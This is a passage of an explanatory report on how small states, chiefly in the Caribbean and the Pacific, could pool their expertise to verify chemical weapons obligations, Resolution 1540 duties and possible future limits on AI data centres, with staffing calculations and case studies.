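# Regional pooling of verification expertise among small states

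## Why small states struggle to verify arms agreements and AI data centres

Regional pooling of verification expertise means that several small states share the people, laboratories and equipment they use to show that they are keeping their arms control agreements. Verification is checking, through documents, measurements or visits, whether a state or company does what an agreement requires. A treaty's basic duties are the same for every state that joins it. Grenada, with some 120,000 people, has to pass the same kinds of law and file the same kinds of report as Germany, with far fewer lawyers, chemists and customs officers. Groups of Caribbean and African governments have responded by sharing coordinators, trainers and laboratories, chiefly to meet their duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The Convention, a 1993 treaty, bans chemical weapons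 and opens chemical plants to inspectors. The resolution, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for them, away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups.

A third set may follow, because some small states now want to host large AI data centres, which someone would have to check if governments ever agreed to limit what companies do with AI.

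### What verification consists of

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member state to name a national authority, the government office that carries out the treaty at home and deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each year, this office must find out which sites in the country make more than 200 tonnes of a broad class of carbon-based chemicals. It then tells the OPCW where each site is, what it mainly does and roughly how much it makes. Trinidad produces both methanol and ammonia in quantity, but only methanol belongs in this declaration, because ammonia contains no carbon. Someone in the office therefore has to know enough chemistry to tell the plants apart, and the office must be able to make companies hand over their figures.

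Next, OPCW staff compare the declaration with earlier ones. For chemicals that the treaty lists by name as weapons or their ingredients, they also compare it with what trading partners reported. They then choose sites to visit, partly at random.

The OPCW gives at least 120 hours' notice before inspecting an ordinary plant like this one, and its inspectors stay no longer than 24 hours. The national authority receives the inspectors, gets them and their equipment through the border and escorts them on site. The inspectors tour the plant, read records and may ask for a sample, which plant staff usually take while the inspectors watch. At a methanol plant, inspectors take measurements mostly to confirm that there are no undeclared listed chemicals.

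In the last stage, the inspectors write a factual report, on which the inspected state may comment. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, then decides, as a political matter, whether a doubt amounts to a breach.

The OPCW carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a small state need not employ any weapons inspectors. It does need a working national authority to make declarations and escort inspectors, and that authority needs a basis in law. Singapore, a wealthy small state, has had such a law since 2000. According to a summary by Legal Wires, a legal information site, it covers offences, information and record-keeping, national and international inspections, confidentiality, and search and seizure. National inspections matter because a government that cannot send its own officers into a plant can only pass on what the company chooses to tell it.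 Grenada also planned to pass its law first. According to NOW Grenada (2013), the government would set up a national authority to supervise the convention at home once both houses of Parliament had passed the bill.

Little of this work shrinks with the size of the country. A state with one chemical plant needs the same statute as a state with four hundred, and it also needs someone who understands the chemical lists and an escort who is available on five days' notice. A country with no chemical industry has less to do, since most of its declarations are only a line or two long, but it still has to establish that it has nothing to declare.

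### Resolution 1540 has duties and no inspectors

Unlike the convention, which binds only the states that joined it, Resolution 1540 binds all UN members. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out their duties. States must not support non-state actors who try to make, acquire, move or use these weapons or their means of delivery. They must adopt and enforce laws to that effect and take other effective measures against proliferation. In practice, those other measures mean accounting for dangerous materials, guarding them, and controlling borders and exports.

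However, nobody inspects states' compliance with Resolution 1540 on site, and neither the Security Council's 1540 Committee nor UNODA has a right to enter a warehouse. The committee, whose mandate runs to 30 November 2032, follows how states carry out the resolution, reports to the Council and matches requests for help with donors. UNODA offers training, support for voluntary national plans, and peer reviews in which states go over one another's arrangements.

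For each state, the 1540 Committee keeps a matrix, a long table of duties in which its experts mark what laws and agencies exist. The matrix for Trinidad and Tobago starts with a list of treaties and memberships, followed by fourteen rows on forbidden acts, from manufacture to financing. Each of these rows has two boxes each for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, one for the law and one for the penalty. That makes 84 boxes on forbidden acts alone, and further sections cover materials, borders and exports. The committee says that the entries come mainly from what governments report, and that the matrix is a tool for arranging assistance and "not a tool for measuring compliance".

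International oversight under Resolution 1540 consists of a declaration and a light check of documents. No inspection team visits to provide technical expertise, so a small government must do all of the technical checking through the offices it already has. In Trinidad and Tobago's matrix, these include the customs service, the coast guard, a board that licenses pesticides and toxic chemicals, the agriculture ministry and the financial intelligence unit, all of which have other main duties.

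### Trinidad and Tobago's missing law

On 14 July 2026 Trinidad and Tobago hosted the yearly meeting of the chemical weapons national authorities of Latin America and the Caribbean. Its foreign minister, Sean Sobers, gave the opening speech, which his ministry published as *Remarks by the Minister of Foreign and CARICOM Affairs* (2026). CARICOM is the Caribbean Community, a regional organisation of fifteen members, most of them small island states. Sobers said that his country has one of the largest petrochemical industries in the Caribbean and exports ammonia and methanol to the world. He also said that the ministry is acting as the national authority until Parliament passes a law that formally establishes one. Officers in the ministry's treaties and legal division do the work.

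The country joined the convention on 24 June 1997, so the law was already 29 years late when he spoke. The 1540 Committee's matrix, which cites a 2012 act and so dates from that year or later, already lists a draft bill on the convention. It has a question mark where it should show whether national law forbids people to manufacture, acquire, possess or develop chemical weapons. It does record a ban on using them, and on assisting, financing or being an accomplice, under an anti-terrorism act of 2005. The box for reporting listed chemicals to the OPCW is empty.

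Sobers promised that the bill would remain a priority, but four months later it had not appeared. Parliament of Trinidad and Tobago's *Bills*, in a copy of 25 November 2026, lists twenty-five bills introduced between 24 March and 24 November, on subjects from maxi-taxis to new plant varieties, and none on chemical weapons. One of them implements a trade agreement with Chile. It went to Parliament in April and had passed by November, so treaty law can pass quickly when the government wants it to. Parliament's page on the minister, *The Honourable Sean Sobers, MP*, includes that bill among those he has debated.

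Trinidad and Tobago passed a biological weapons law in 2012 that may still not be in force. According to Parliament's *The Bacteriological (Biological) and Toxin Weapons Bill, 2010* (2010), a first bill went to the House in January 2010 and lapsed that April. Parliament's *The Bacteriological (Biological) and Toxin Weapons Bill, 2011* (2011) records that a second bill, which needed a three-fifths majority, passed both houses in April 2012 and became Act 4 of 2012 that May. The act takes effect only when the President proclaims it, and in August 2026 Parliament still listed it as awaiting proclamation. If that entry is right, the law has gone fourteen years without taking effect. Yet the 1540 Committee's matrix repeatedly cites Act 4 of 2012 as the source of its "yes" entries for biological weapons. Checks that rely on documents have this weakness because a table of laws can show that an act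 exists without showing whether anyone can use it.

A shortage of expertise explains less of this than first appears. Sobers said that his country has consistently met its responsibilities under the convention, and a ministry can declare plants and escort inspectors without a statute as long as the companies cooperate. The biological weapons bill was drafted, debated and voted on, but it still needed a decision by the government, which no shared expert could have made. The shortage of people does show in the chemical weapons authority, which treaty lawyers run alongside the country's other treaty work, even though the country is full of chemical plants. Outside pressure had also been tried. A plan of action by Parliamentarians for Global Action (2019), a network of legislators, was apparently drawn up for Trinidad and Tobago and encouraged members to press ministries for draft bills and an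 updated report to the 1540 Committee. The national report behind the matrix dates from April 2006.

Trinidad and Tobago also has standing in the field. It co-chairs the regional network of national authorities with Bolivia and has won a seat on the Security Council for 2027 and 2028. Every Council member sits on the 1540 Committee, so the country will soon help track how other states carry out duties that, according to its own matrix, it has half completed itself.

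Smaller neighbours are at an earlier stage. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines held its first national workshop on the Biological Weapons Convention in September 2026, according to NBC SVG's *SVG hosts first National Workshop on Biological Weapons Convention implementation* (2026). The convention has been in force since 1975. The organisers trained more than thirty people to help prepare the country's first confidence-building report, a yearly statement about laboratories and related work that members of the convention exchange. The UN unit that serves the convention helped to run the workshop, and the United States paid for it. The gap here is plainly one of skills, which countries can share. Caribbean governments had already shared a coordinator for Resolution 1540 through CARICOM. UNODA calls regionally coordinated approaches one of the most efficient ways to help states carry out the resolution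 better, though it runs some of them itself and so is not a neutral judge.

### The data centres of July 2026

On 10 July, four days before Sobers's speech, his government signed two memorandums of understanding with American companies for very large data centres. The Associated Press reported that Ernst & Young would work with other firms towards a 300-megawatt (MW) site, and Hummingbird AI Holdings towards a 150 MW one. The memorandums were the first of their kind with a Caribbean country, and the prime minister's office said that the US government had helped to bring the parties together. According to government figures in Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Govt says AI Data Centre concerns will be addressed* (2026), the Hummingbird site could grow to 500 MW, and the first commercial operations would begin in early 2028 if the companies' investigations go well.

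Dominic Smith, the minister for public administration and artificial intelligence, told the newspaper two days after the signing that the memoranda set up a framework for collaboration and due diligence and approved no project. Caribbean360, a regional news site, described them as non-binding and noted that the authorities had granted no construction approvals or environmental permits. Nothing made public since then appears to have changed that. *Dedicated AI Data Centre Could Position T&T As Regional Digital Leader*, a report by the state broadcaster TTT, says the government is "actively exploring" an AI data centre at Debe, in the south of Trinidad, which suggests the project is still at the planning stage.

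One data centre is already under construction. In July a Sunday newspaper suggested that the government was quietly advancing an AI data centre. *Govt confirms that Tier 4 data centre under construction* (Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, 2026) reports the ministry's reply that the building is a secure store for government data, begun by the previous administration. "Tier 4" rates how well a site keeps running through failures and has nothing to do with AI. The ministry said the proposed AI sites have a different technical design, investment model and purpose. Journalists who follow the subject had trouble telling the two kinds of data centre apart, and future inspectors might too.

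By the end of 2026, neither the chemical weapons law nor the data centres existed, but only the data centres have investors pushing for them.

### Why anyone would want to inspect one

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of them, full of accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Power lines or a power station supply electricity, cooling systems remove heat, and fast cables let thousands of accelerators work on one problem. Engineers give the size of a data centre in megawatts because electricity limits it. If each accelerator takes 1.5 to 3 kilowatts, including its share of servers, network and cooling, 300 MW would run 100,000 to 200,000 of them.

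An AI data centre can do two jobs, as Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group explained to GZERO Media (2026). Training makes a new model, needs enormous amounts of computing, and can happen almost anywhere that has power. Inference uses a finished model to answer users, and it works better close to them because they notice even small delays. Trinidad, a gas-rich island of 1.5 million people, is therefore a possible location. Natural gas generates nearly all of its electricity, and several undersea cables pass through.

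Suppose governments agreed to cap the computing that goes into any one model, or to stop companies from training a new one until it had passed safety tests. Each signatory would want to know that the others were complying. But from outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' queries. The chips may be identical, and the only difference is the workload, the computing job they are running. Identifying the workload takes either access to the site or monitoring instruments. Researchers have proposed several such instruments, at varying stages of readiness.

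Small host states matter because of West's point about training. If a limit applied only in the United States and China, a company could move a training run to a country that had cheap electricity and had not signed the agreement. A lasting agreement would have to cover the host state, meaning the state where the data centre is located.

There is a serious case for having the United States, rather than the host state, do the verification. Both companies in Trinidad's memorandums are American, and the accelerators would very probably be American designs. Washington could attach conditions to chip exports and check on the data centre's operator, needing only visas from Port of Spain. That would be cheaper, and the inspectors would know more. But Trinidad and every other party to the agreement would have to take Washington's word about a building on Trinidadian soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention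 instead makes each state answerable for the plants on its territory, whoever owns them, and provides for international inspections. Under that model, Trinidad and Tobago would need a national AI authority, backed by law, to declare the site and escort the inspectors. Its record on chemical weapons verification suggests that setting one up might be slow.

As far as the public record shows, no binding international agreement requires checks on AI data centres. The most general AI treaty so far is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in 2024. It obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to report on how they do so. It does not limit computing or provide for data centre inspections. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 comes a little closer. The "related materials" that states must control include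 equipment on national control lists that could help someone to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. On a generous reading, a state that lists advanced chips could count them as related materials. Customs officers would then have a reason to inspect chip shipments, but they would not learn how the chips were used after installation.

Whether small states could verify AI data centres is still a hypothetical question, because nobody has concluded an agreement to verify and, in Trinidad's case, nobody has started building the data centres. It is still worth asking early, because the chemical weapons law shows that preparation can take decades, and the data centres' backers speak of 2028.

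### Other small states that want data centres

Like Trinidad and Tobago, other small states are trying to attract AI data centres. GZERO Media's August 2026 survey includes Mauritius, which is less than half the size of Trinidad and Tobago. Mauritius hosts ten smaller telecom data centres and is paying for more undersea cables so that it can take larger AI sites. Costa Rica, which gets 98 per cent of its electricity from renewable sources, is offering companies a lower carbon footprint. Some larger countries, such as Malaysia and Kenya, are further along.

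Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, told a party conference on 15 November that his government had approved a memorandum on AI infrastructure with a group of overseas investors, according to The Gleaner's *Jamaica to explore establishment of AI infrastructure, MOU signed with overseas investors* (2026). He gave no details. Three days later, after some public alarm, his information minister, Dana Morris Dixon, insisted that there was no deal and that the memorandum was only exploratory. According to The Gleaner's *AI plans under scrutiny* (2026), she set two conditions for the exploration, that the project not affect the island's water systems and that it not draw on the electricity grid. Wayne Purboo, a Jamaican-born vice-president of Amazon, wanted the government to go faster. In The Gleaner's *AI MONEY TRAIN* (2026), he urged it to make sure nothing stood in the way and suggested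 that lawmakers could pick the best of other countries' existing regulations.

The debate over data centres in Jamaica, as in Trinidad, has been about water, power, noise and jobs, which are the effects neighbours would notice. The government has not published the memorandum, and neither of the two conditions it has announced covers what the chips would compute or who might check.

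## Deciding which verification tasks small states can share

Checking a methanol plant or an AI data centre involves eight tasks: drafting the law, licensing companies to make or import the goods it covers, collecting declarations, escorting visiting inspectors, taking measurements on site, analysing samples in a laboratory, judging whether the findings amount to a breach, and punishing any breach. Pooling helps a great deal with some of these tasks and hardly at all with others.

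### Four questions about each task

A government can sort the tasks by putting the same four questions to each:

1. Does the task need a minimum number of specialists, however small the country?
2. Does the work come up only now and then?
3. Could an outsider do it, meaning someone from another country or a private firm?
4. Does it need state power, the authority to make a company or a person comply?

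Small states save money by sharing a verification task when it needs several specialists but gives them little to do. Sharing is practical only if an outsider can do the work. If a task requires state power, the government keeps the part that involves giving orders and can share the rest.

Small governments are expensive because some posts have to exist whatever the population. *How to Manage Government-Sector Remuneration and Staffing in Small States* (Carroll, Thévenot and Walker, 2025), a note for the International Monetary Fund, puts government pay at 16.5 per cent of GDP in microstates (those with fewer than 200,000 people), against 9.4 per cent in advanced economies. Small developing states with larger populations spend 8.6 per cent, hardly more than the 8.2 per cent of emerging economies in general. Grenada is a microstate and Trinidad and Tobago is not, so a general shortage of staff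 is a better argument for pooling in Grenada than in Trinidad and Tobago.

The argument holds in both countries for narrow fields of expertise. Carroll and colleagues mention lawyers with particular expertise and doctors with rare specialties, whom a small government needs but cannot keep busy full-time. Other officials end up doing several jobs, and critical work may not get enough attention. The treaty lawyers who run Trinidad's chemical weapons authority are in roughly this position.

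Whether specialists sit idle depends on how often their work comes up. Customs officers search cargo every day, so a state gains nothing by sharing them, but the inspector of a country's only chemical plant may have just a few weeks' work a year.

Small states can give outsiders more tasks than one might expect. Italy defends San Marino, and citizens of Liechtenstein can turn to Swiss consulates abroad. An outsider may even be the better choice for auditing, because auditors in very small states often have conflicts of interest. In *Regional Service Delivery among Small Island Developing States of the Pacific*, a study of twenty pooling schemes, Dornan and Newton Cain (2013) credit regional audits with avoiding these conflicts. Regional inspectors should have the same advantage, since national inspectors would be checking companies that their own government is trying to attract.

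State power is harder to share than expertise. According to UNIDIR's *Implementing Resolution 1540* (2008), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, the resolution obliges each state to back its controls with criminal or civil penalties. The resolution mentions regional organisations only once, in its preamble. States are therefore free to pool, but any powers for a regional body would have to come from their governments. Blake's *Experiences and Opportunities for Capacity Sharing through Regional Co-operation and Integration*, a paper for a conference in 2000, described how the smaller islands within CARICOM share a court system, a central bank and a single directorate of civil aviation. Those islands had the advantage of centuries under shared colonial administration. Elsewhere, giving a foreign inspector the right to enter a plant would take new law in each state.

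The table gives rough answers for a small state with one or two sites to check.

| Task | Minimum number of specialists | Only now and then? | Could an outsider do it? | State power? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting law | One or two | Yes | Yes | Only to pass it | Share the drafting |
| Licensing | A few, to classify goods | No, if trade is steady | Can advise | Yes | Keep, with shared advice |
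| Collecting declarations | One or two | Yearly | Can check them | Yes, to make companies report | Keep, with shared checking |
| Escorting visitors | One or two | Yes, at short notice | Hardly | Yes, at the border and the gate | Keep |
| Measuring on site | Several | Yes | Yes | Only to get in | Share |
| Laboratory analysis | Several, with equipment | Yes | Yes | No | Share |
| Judging compliance | A few | Yes | Can report findings | Yes, for the verdict | Share the findings, keep the verdict |
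| Punishing breaches | None beyond ordinary prosecutors | Rarely | No | Yes | Keep |

States can share only part of the work in several verification tasks. An adviser in another country can tell an official which chemicals belong in the yearly declaration, but only the state can make the company hand over its production figures. On compliance, a regional team could report the facts and leave the judgment to governments, as OPCW inspectors do.

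Escorting inspectors is hard to share, even though it takes few people and happens rarely. Inspectors come at short notice, so the escort must already be in the country, know the plant manager, and be able to get the inspectors' equipment through customs that morning.

Pacific leaders adopted their own test for pooling services in the Pacific Plan of 2005, a programme for regional cooperation. Governments were to ask whether the market could provide the service, whether a national or local government could, and whether states would keep their effective sovereignty. The market question is a useful addition because states have no reason to set up a regional office for a job that a commercial firm can do well.

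However, passing such a test did not make governments cooperate. Bulk buying of fuel was one of the plan's priorities, but only five small states signed up to pursue it. According to Dornan and Newton Cain, several of them wanted to be the storage hub, and the project stopped at the feasibility-study stage in 2011, when donor funding ran out.

### Four things that states can share

The lightest form of pooling is a regional coordinator, an official in a regional organisation who helps several governments carry out the same obligation. The coordinator can draft model laws, advise on licences and help ministries with their declarations and reports. Governments risk little by accepting a coordinator, who gives them no orders. The coordinator may also have plenty to do, because many measures against weapons of mass destruction also help with more conventional threats, such as small arms and cross-border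 crime, as UNIDIR points out. But a coordinator cannot bring a law into force, the stage at which Trinidad's biological weapons act stalled.

In RNZ's *Academics advise new approach to Pacific pooling resources*, Matthew Dornan recommended that regional bodies advise national ones rather than provide services themselves. His study with Newton Cain was more favourable to regional services, finding that the Pacific's fisheries agencies register and monitor vessels, and collect and analyse data, more cheaply than the islands could individually. This work resembles verification, but tuna migrate between countries' waters, which gives every member a direct stake in the others' figures. That reason for sharing doesn't apply to a chemical plant, which stays in one country.

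A shared training centre lets states pool teachers and courses while the people it trains go on working for their own governments. It suits tasks that each state must do itself, such as licensing, collecting declarations and escorting. It saves much less for on-site measurement, because each state still needs a full set of specialists and has too little work for them.

Dornan and Newton Cain object that almost 60 per cent of the Pacific pooling schemes aimed partly to build up national staff, which they think contradicts the purpose of pooling. Their objection seems too strong for verification, because somebody on the island must be able to meet the inspectors whatever the region shares. Trained people also leave. Carroll and colleagues report that St Kitts and Nevis has 2.4 nationals living abroad for each person living in the country.

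States can share a laboratory's analysts and expensive instruments by sending samples to it. The analysts never enter a plant, so they need no powers over it. Caribbean states have long shared laboratory work on disease. Blake describes the Caribbean Epidemiology Centre, founded in 1975, which provided a reference laboratory service to 21 members in fields such as virology and immunology. A shared laboratory covers only one of the eight tasks, but a small state could hardly staff that one alone.

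An inspecting team consists of specialists who can visit a site in any member state, take measurements, read records and report their findings. The team handles measurement and the factual part of judging compliance. It needs permission to enter, so it is the hardest form of pooling to agree on, but it also replaces the most staff.

A working example is the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), based in Vanuatu, which audits airports and airlines for its ten member states. These states have little air traffic but the same duties as large countries under international aviation rules (PASO 2025). According to the World Bank's *Pacific Aviation Safety Office Reform Project Second Additional Financing* (2018), the office has no enforcement power and only advises each state's own regulator, which decides whether to follow the advice. PASO's members thus share the auditing and leave decisions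 to national regulators, the same division as in the table.

### How much an inspecting team saves

Suppose checking an AI data centre takes six specialists, each covering a different field, such as chip hardware, networks or power supply. Each specialist works 180 days a year and spends 20 days on an inspection, including preparation and the report. These figures are assumed, since no agreement yet sets real ones.

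Inspecting one site twice a year takes 40 of each specialist's 180 days, or 22 per cent. If a state employed its own team, its six specialists would have nothing to inspect for more than three-quarters of the year.

If four states with one site each hire their own six-person teams, they need 24 people, each busy 22 per cent of the time. A single shared team of six can make the same eight inspections a year, which takes 160 of each person's 180 days, or 89 per cent.

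Six people is too few in practice, because a single illness or resignation removes a whole specialism. With nine, the work still takes 6 × 160 = 960 days, but the team has 9 × 180 = 1,620 days available, so utilisation falls to 59 per cent. Nine people cost more than six, but that is still 15 fewer than 24.

| Arrangement for four states with one site each | People | Share of working days in use |
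|---|---|---|
| Separate national teams | 24 | 22% |
| One shared team, no cover | 6 | 89% |
| One shared team with cover | 9 | 59% |
| Two shared teams, so that two sites can have visits at once | 12 | 44% |

The 59 per cent is an average, and the work may be spread unevenly. If each person knows only one field, three extra people can provide a deputy in only three of the six. The other three specialists still work 160 days a year, and inspections still stop when one of them leaves. Nine people give proper cover only if each can work in two fields, so that every field has three people. Cross-training therefore matters as much as headcount, and the calculation assumes it has been done.

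The saving comes entirely from using specialists' idle time. Let *u* be the share of a specialist's year that one state's sites take up. If *n* states share one team, the team's use is *n* × *u*, which must stay below 100 per cent. With *u* at 22 per cent, a team of six can serve four states, but a fifth would bring its use to about 110 per cent. If an agreement required inspectors to stay at each site all year, *u* would be 100 per cent. Every site would then need its own six people, and the states would gain only some cover for absences.

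PASO's figures can be used to check the assumptions. In 2018 the World Bank counted nine inspectors in its pool, two each for airworthiness, flight operations, air traffic and security and one for aerodromes, with up to ten others helping as needed. They carried out 272 days of oversight across ten states in 2014 and 426 in 2017. Nine inspectors working 180 days each would have had 1,620 days available, so the work in 2017 would have filled only 26 per cent of their time, and less excluding the days worked by the extra helpers.

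States can put off inspections they are meant to have. In 2015, members of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) carried out only half of the yearly programme it had recommended, though the figure had risen to 80 per cent by 2017. When PASO employed full-time inspectors and charged by the day, it ran at a loss because it could not bill enough days to cover their salaries. A review then advised it to use a register of inspectors instead, which avoids paying for idle time. However, inspectors on a register have other work and may not be free at short notice.

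Assessments of the office differ. Dornan and Newton Cain listed it in 2013 among the schemes that had not succeeded, because of low demand and financial trouble. The Asian Development Bank, which financed the project to establish the office, considered the concept proven in its evaluation, *Establishment of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office Project (Pacific Region)*, but warned that building up regional expertise would take many years. PASO (2022) describes the long reform that followed, carried out with World Bank funding, as an outstanding success. Both favourable assessments come from interested parties, but the growth in inspection days partly supports them. A shared inspectorate can evidently work, but this one spent most of its first decade short of work and money.

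### Where the gain shrinks

The worked example assumes that the eight visits take place one after another through the year. If two states need a visit at the same time, the team must have twelve people, half of the original 24. If all four need one at once, it must have all 24, and pooling saves no posts. That could happen if a new rule set the same deadline for everyone, or if the same fault turned up in equipment at all four sites. Scheduling can spread out routine visits but not emergencies.

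Demand for aviation safety audits in the Pacific has risen and fallen across countries at the same time. Scoop's *Positive Outlook Forecast For Pacific Aviation Safety And Security Services* reports that the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) had 519 audit workdays in 2019, 239 in 2020, when the pandemic closed borders across the region, and 683 in 2021. Low demand in one of PASO's ten member countries therefore could not offset high demand in another.

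Travel also uses up spare time. Each member of a shared team of six has 20 spare days a year, or two and a half for each of the team's eight trips. If inter-island flights and waits for connections add three days to each trip, every specialist needs 184 days a year but has only 180. National teams would not have this problem. Dornan and Newton Cain argue that remoteness and small size, the usual reasons for pooling, also make pooling costly. The Caribbean is less scattered than the Pacific, but Blake, who favours regional cooperation, accepts that it will not fully offset the cost of being small, because islands usually have to duplicate some things.

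All the sites may also be in one state. A country with four data centres would take up 89 per cent of a six-person team's time, and its neighbours would have nothing for the team to inspect. Trinidad and Tobago is closer to this case than to the example. Both sites in its July memorandums are in the country, and if the companies built them, inspecting each twice a year would take up 44 per cent of a national team's time. Neighbours might still help pay for a shared team to be reassured about what was going on in Trinidad, but they would save no staff.

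Unequal benefits have broken up Pacific schemes before. Seven island governments, including Fiji's, owned shares in the airline Air Pacific in the 1970s and 1980s. The others came to think Fiji was gaining most from it and were reluctant to put in more capital, and Nauru and Samoa started their own airlines.

Members can also quarrel for other reasons, and nothing obliges them to stay. If one of the four states leaves, the remaining three each pay a third of the cost instead of a quarter, for a team of six that is now busy only 67 per cent of the time. If two leave, the others each pay half. Even if every state stays, a government that refuses to admit inspectors from a neighbour it is in dispute with may lose one or two of the six specialisms needed for a full inspection.

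Civil servants may also resist. Dornan and Newton Cain observe that pooling takes jobs and donor-funded projects away from a small group of officials, who notice the loss, while the public does not notice the thinly spread benefits. In the example, pooling would mean 15 fewer posts. This objection is weaker for verification than for most public services, because few small states have ever filled such posts, and a government that has never employed a specialist in data centre networks, for example, would not have to dismiss one.

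Of the Pacific's twenty regional schemes, eleven had some success, eight mostly failed and one was too new to judge. The successful ones tended to be non-commercial and to fill a clear gap, and shared inspectors would meet both conditions. But donors paid for more than 80 per cent of the average scheme, so a scheme's survival is weak evidence that its members valued it. Some governments resisted paying even $1,000 towards a regional office that advised them on telecommunications rules.

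## How the Caribbean used a regional coordinator for Resolution 1540

For about ten years O'Neil Hamilton, a Jamaican diplomat, helped fourteen states carry out Resolution 1540: all of CARICOM's members except Montserrat, a British territory. *Southern Flows* (Finlay, 2014) calls his post the first of its kind, but Brian Finlay worked at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that had helped set up the programme, so he is not a neutral source.

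Hamilton had no power to give orders, so his decade as regional coordinator is a fair test of how much advice alone can help governments with few specialists.

### Why so little had happened

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 and called on every state to report what it was doing to implement it. Two years later, 129 of the UN's 191 members had sent a first report, according to the 1540 Committee (2006). An editor's note in Finlay's book wrongly claims that no CARICOM member was among them. Jamaica had reported in April 2005. Hamilton, who wrote the book's Caribbean chapter, counts two adequate reports from the region by 2006. Much of what the others sent was brief remarks about terrorism laws or pesticide controls.

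Every CARICOM government said it had trouble getting answers from its own ministries. Officials also had to report on two earlier counter-terrorism resolutions, which they found burdensome, and Hamilton thinks they came to see reporting as optional. CARICOM states traded little in strategic goods, which are products such as certain pumps, chemicals and electronics that have ordinary uses but could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Hamilton complains that the committee kept telling governments what the resolution required but hardly ever how to meet those requirements.

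The region also had worse problems. In September 2004, five months after the Council's vote, Hurricane Ivan hit Grenada and caused losses of about twice the country's yearly output. Murder rates and the trade in guns were rising across the Caribbean.

### From a cricket tournament to a joint request

In June 2008 the CARICOM ambassadors at the UN recommended that the region carry out the resolution collectively, according to *CARICOM states moving together to implement WMD non-proliferation*, a report in the Guyanese newspaper Stabroek News. They had a recent precedent. For the 2007 Cricket World Cup, which the Caribbean hosted, heads of government had adopted a security plan that let the islands pool police and soldiers. Hamilton had coordinated the region's security diplomacy for the tournament.

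Pooling was easier for the World Cup because it had a fixed date and an attack on one host would have frightened visitors away from all of them. Its lasting benefits were smaller than its organisers had hoped. Hamilton, writing in Finlay's book six years later, admits that several states had struggled to maintain the detection work they had set up for the matches.

CARICOM then became the first subregional body to ask the 1540 Committee for help, requesting a coordinator, assistance in drafting laws, and training for border officials. Hamilton began work in June 2009, though CARICOM's *United Nations Security Council (UNSC) Resolution 1540* dates the programme's formal start to January 2010.

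Officials from eleven Caribbean governments met in Kingston that June for a workshop on export controls and shipping, organised by the Stimson Center with CARICOM and the Organization of American States. Alex Reed of the Stimson Center describes a tour of the port, where Jamaica had spent heavily on monitoring and screening cargo, often with American support. Several visitors realised how far behind their own ports were.

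The tour also showed them what they might gain. A scanner or search procedure that finds smuggled nuclear material will also find drugs and guns, and a better customs service collects more revenue. Caribbean governments could therefore use nonproliferation money, with the donors' approval, on problems they cared about more. Finlay's colleagues had promoted this "dual-benefit" approach with funding from Finland, and Hamilton credits it most for the region's change of attitude.

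### What the coordinator did

The programme began with a desk review of members' laws, part of a one-year project that the Center for International Trade and Security at the University of Georgia, in the United States, took on for the CARICOM secretariat. According to CARICOM, the center's staff were to compare every member's laws on the physical protection of dangerous materials and on financial, export and border controls with international practice, and identify the gaps. They would then work out with Hamilton which institutions lacked people or training.

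According to Shirazyan's *'Synergies of Strengths'* (2018), Hamilton's team did more than read statutes. It also asked which agencies were responsible for enforcing strategic trade controls and whether those agencies had ever handled a proliferation case. Many states had no system of such controls.

This task was well suited to sharing, because each of the fourteen governments would otherwise have had to hire its own lawyers or, more probably, would have gone without them.

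The next product was a model law that each parliament could adapt. CARICOM wanted it to cover exports, re-exports, goods in transit and brokers, who arrange deals without handling the cargo. Exports alone were not enough, because Caribbean states make few strategic goods but handle many from elsewhere. Kingston was already the fifth busiest port in the Americas outside the United States, and much of its business is trans-shipment, in which containers move from one ship to another without the goods entering the country.

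To work, the model law needs an office that issues licences and a list of the goods that require them. A later forum at Wilton Park, a British conference centre, set out a common licensing framework and an outline of a control list for the region. By then the model law was several years old, but member states were still asking for help to establish the offices and enforcement needed to apply it.

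Training customs officers went faster. According to CARICOM, the programme ran the Caribbean's first course in commodity identification in July 2010, together with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the University of the West Indies in Trinidad. Control lists usually describe goods by technical function, which is little help to someone inspecting a crate. This kind of training groups goods by what an officer can see or look up: shape, size, weight, markings, packaging and price. An officer who doesn't know what a valve does may still notice that it is made of an unusual metal and costs far too much for the waterworks named on the label.

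The programme also planned sessions on chemical controls with the OPCW for May 2011, and courses with the World Customs Organization on using trade data to identify suspicious shipments. Officers still needed help with individual cases. Hamilton points out that a small customs service has to ask countries with more experience whether a product often leaves their ports, or whether they have refused the exporter a licence before.

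The rest of the job was correspondence and diplomacy. Finlay writes that in the resolution's early years, most governments that wanted help asked for money while most donors offered technical advice, and many requests were too vague for anyone to act on. A regional official who knew both sides could write better requests. On 5 July 2019 Hamilton asked the 1540 Committee for a course for national points of contact, the officials who deal with the committee on their governments' behalf. The course opened in Barbados on 10 September, according to the 1540 Committee's *Information Note* (2019). Nine states attended, and Canada covered the cost.

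Hamilton also looked for work that could meet several obligations at once. A law that controls dangerous chemicals can meet a duty under the Chemical Weapons Convention and another under Resolution 1540, so he encouraged governments to treat the two duties together. In 2016 he represented the region's programme at a Security Council debate on non-proliferation.

The coordinator's brief kept growing. According to Hamilton's *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* (2019), he joined a regional body on health security in May 2017, and that August his programme began working more closely with the World Organisation for Animal Health. Much like the overstretched national officials he was there to relieve, he was now covering customs, chemicals, disease and counter-terrorism alone, and he was doing so for fourteen countries.

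### Counting reports and laws

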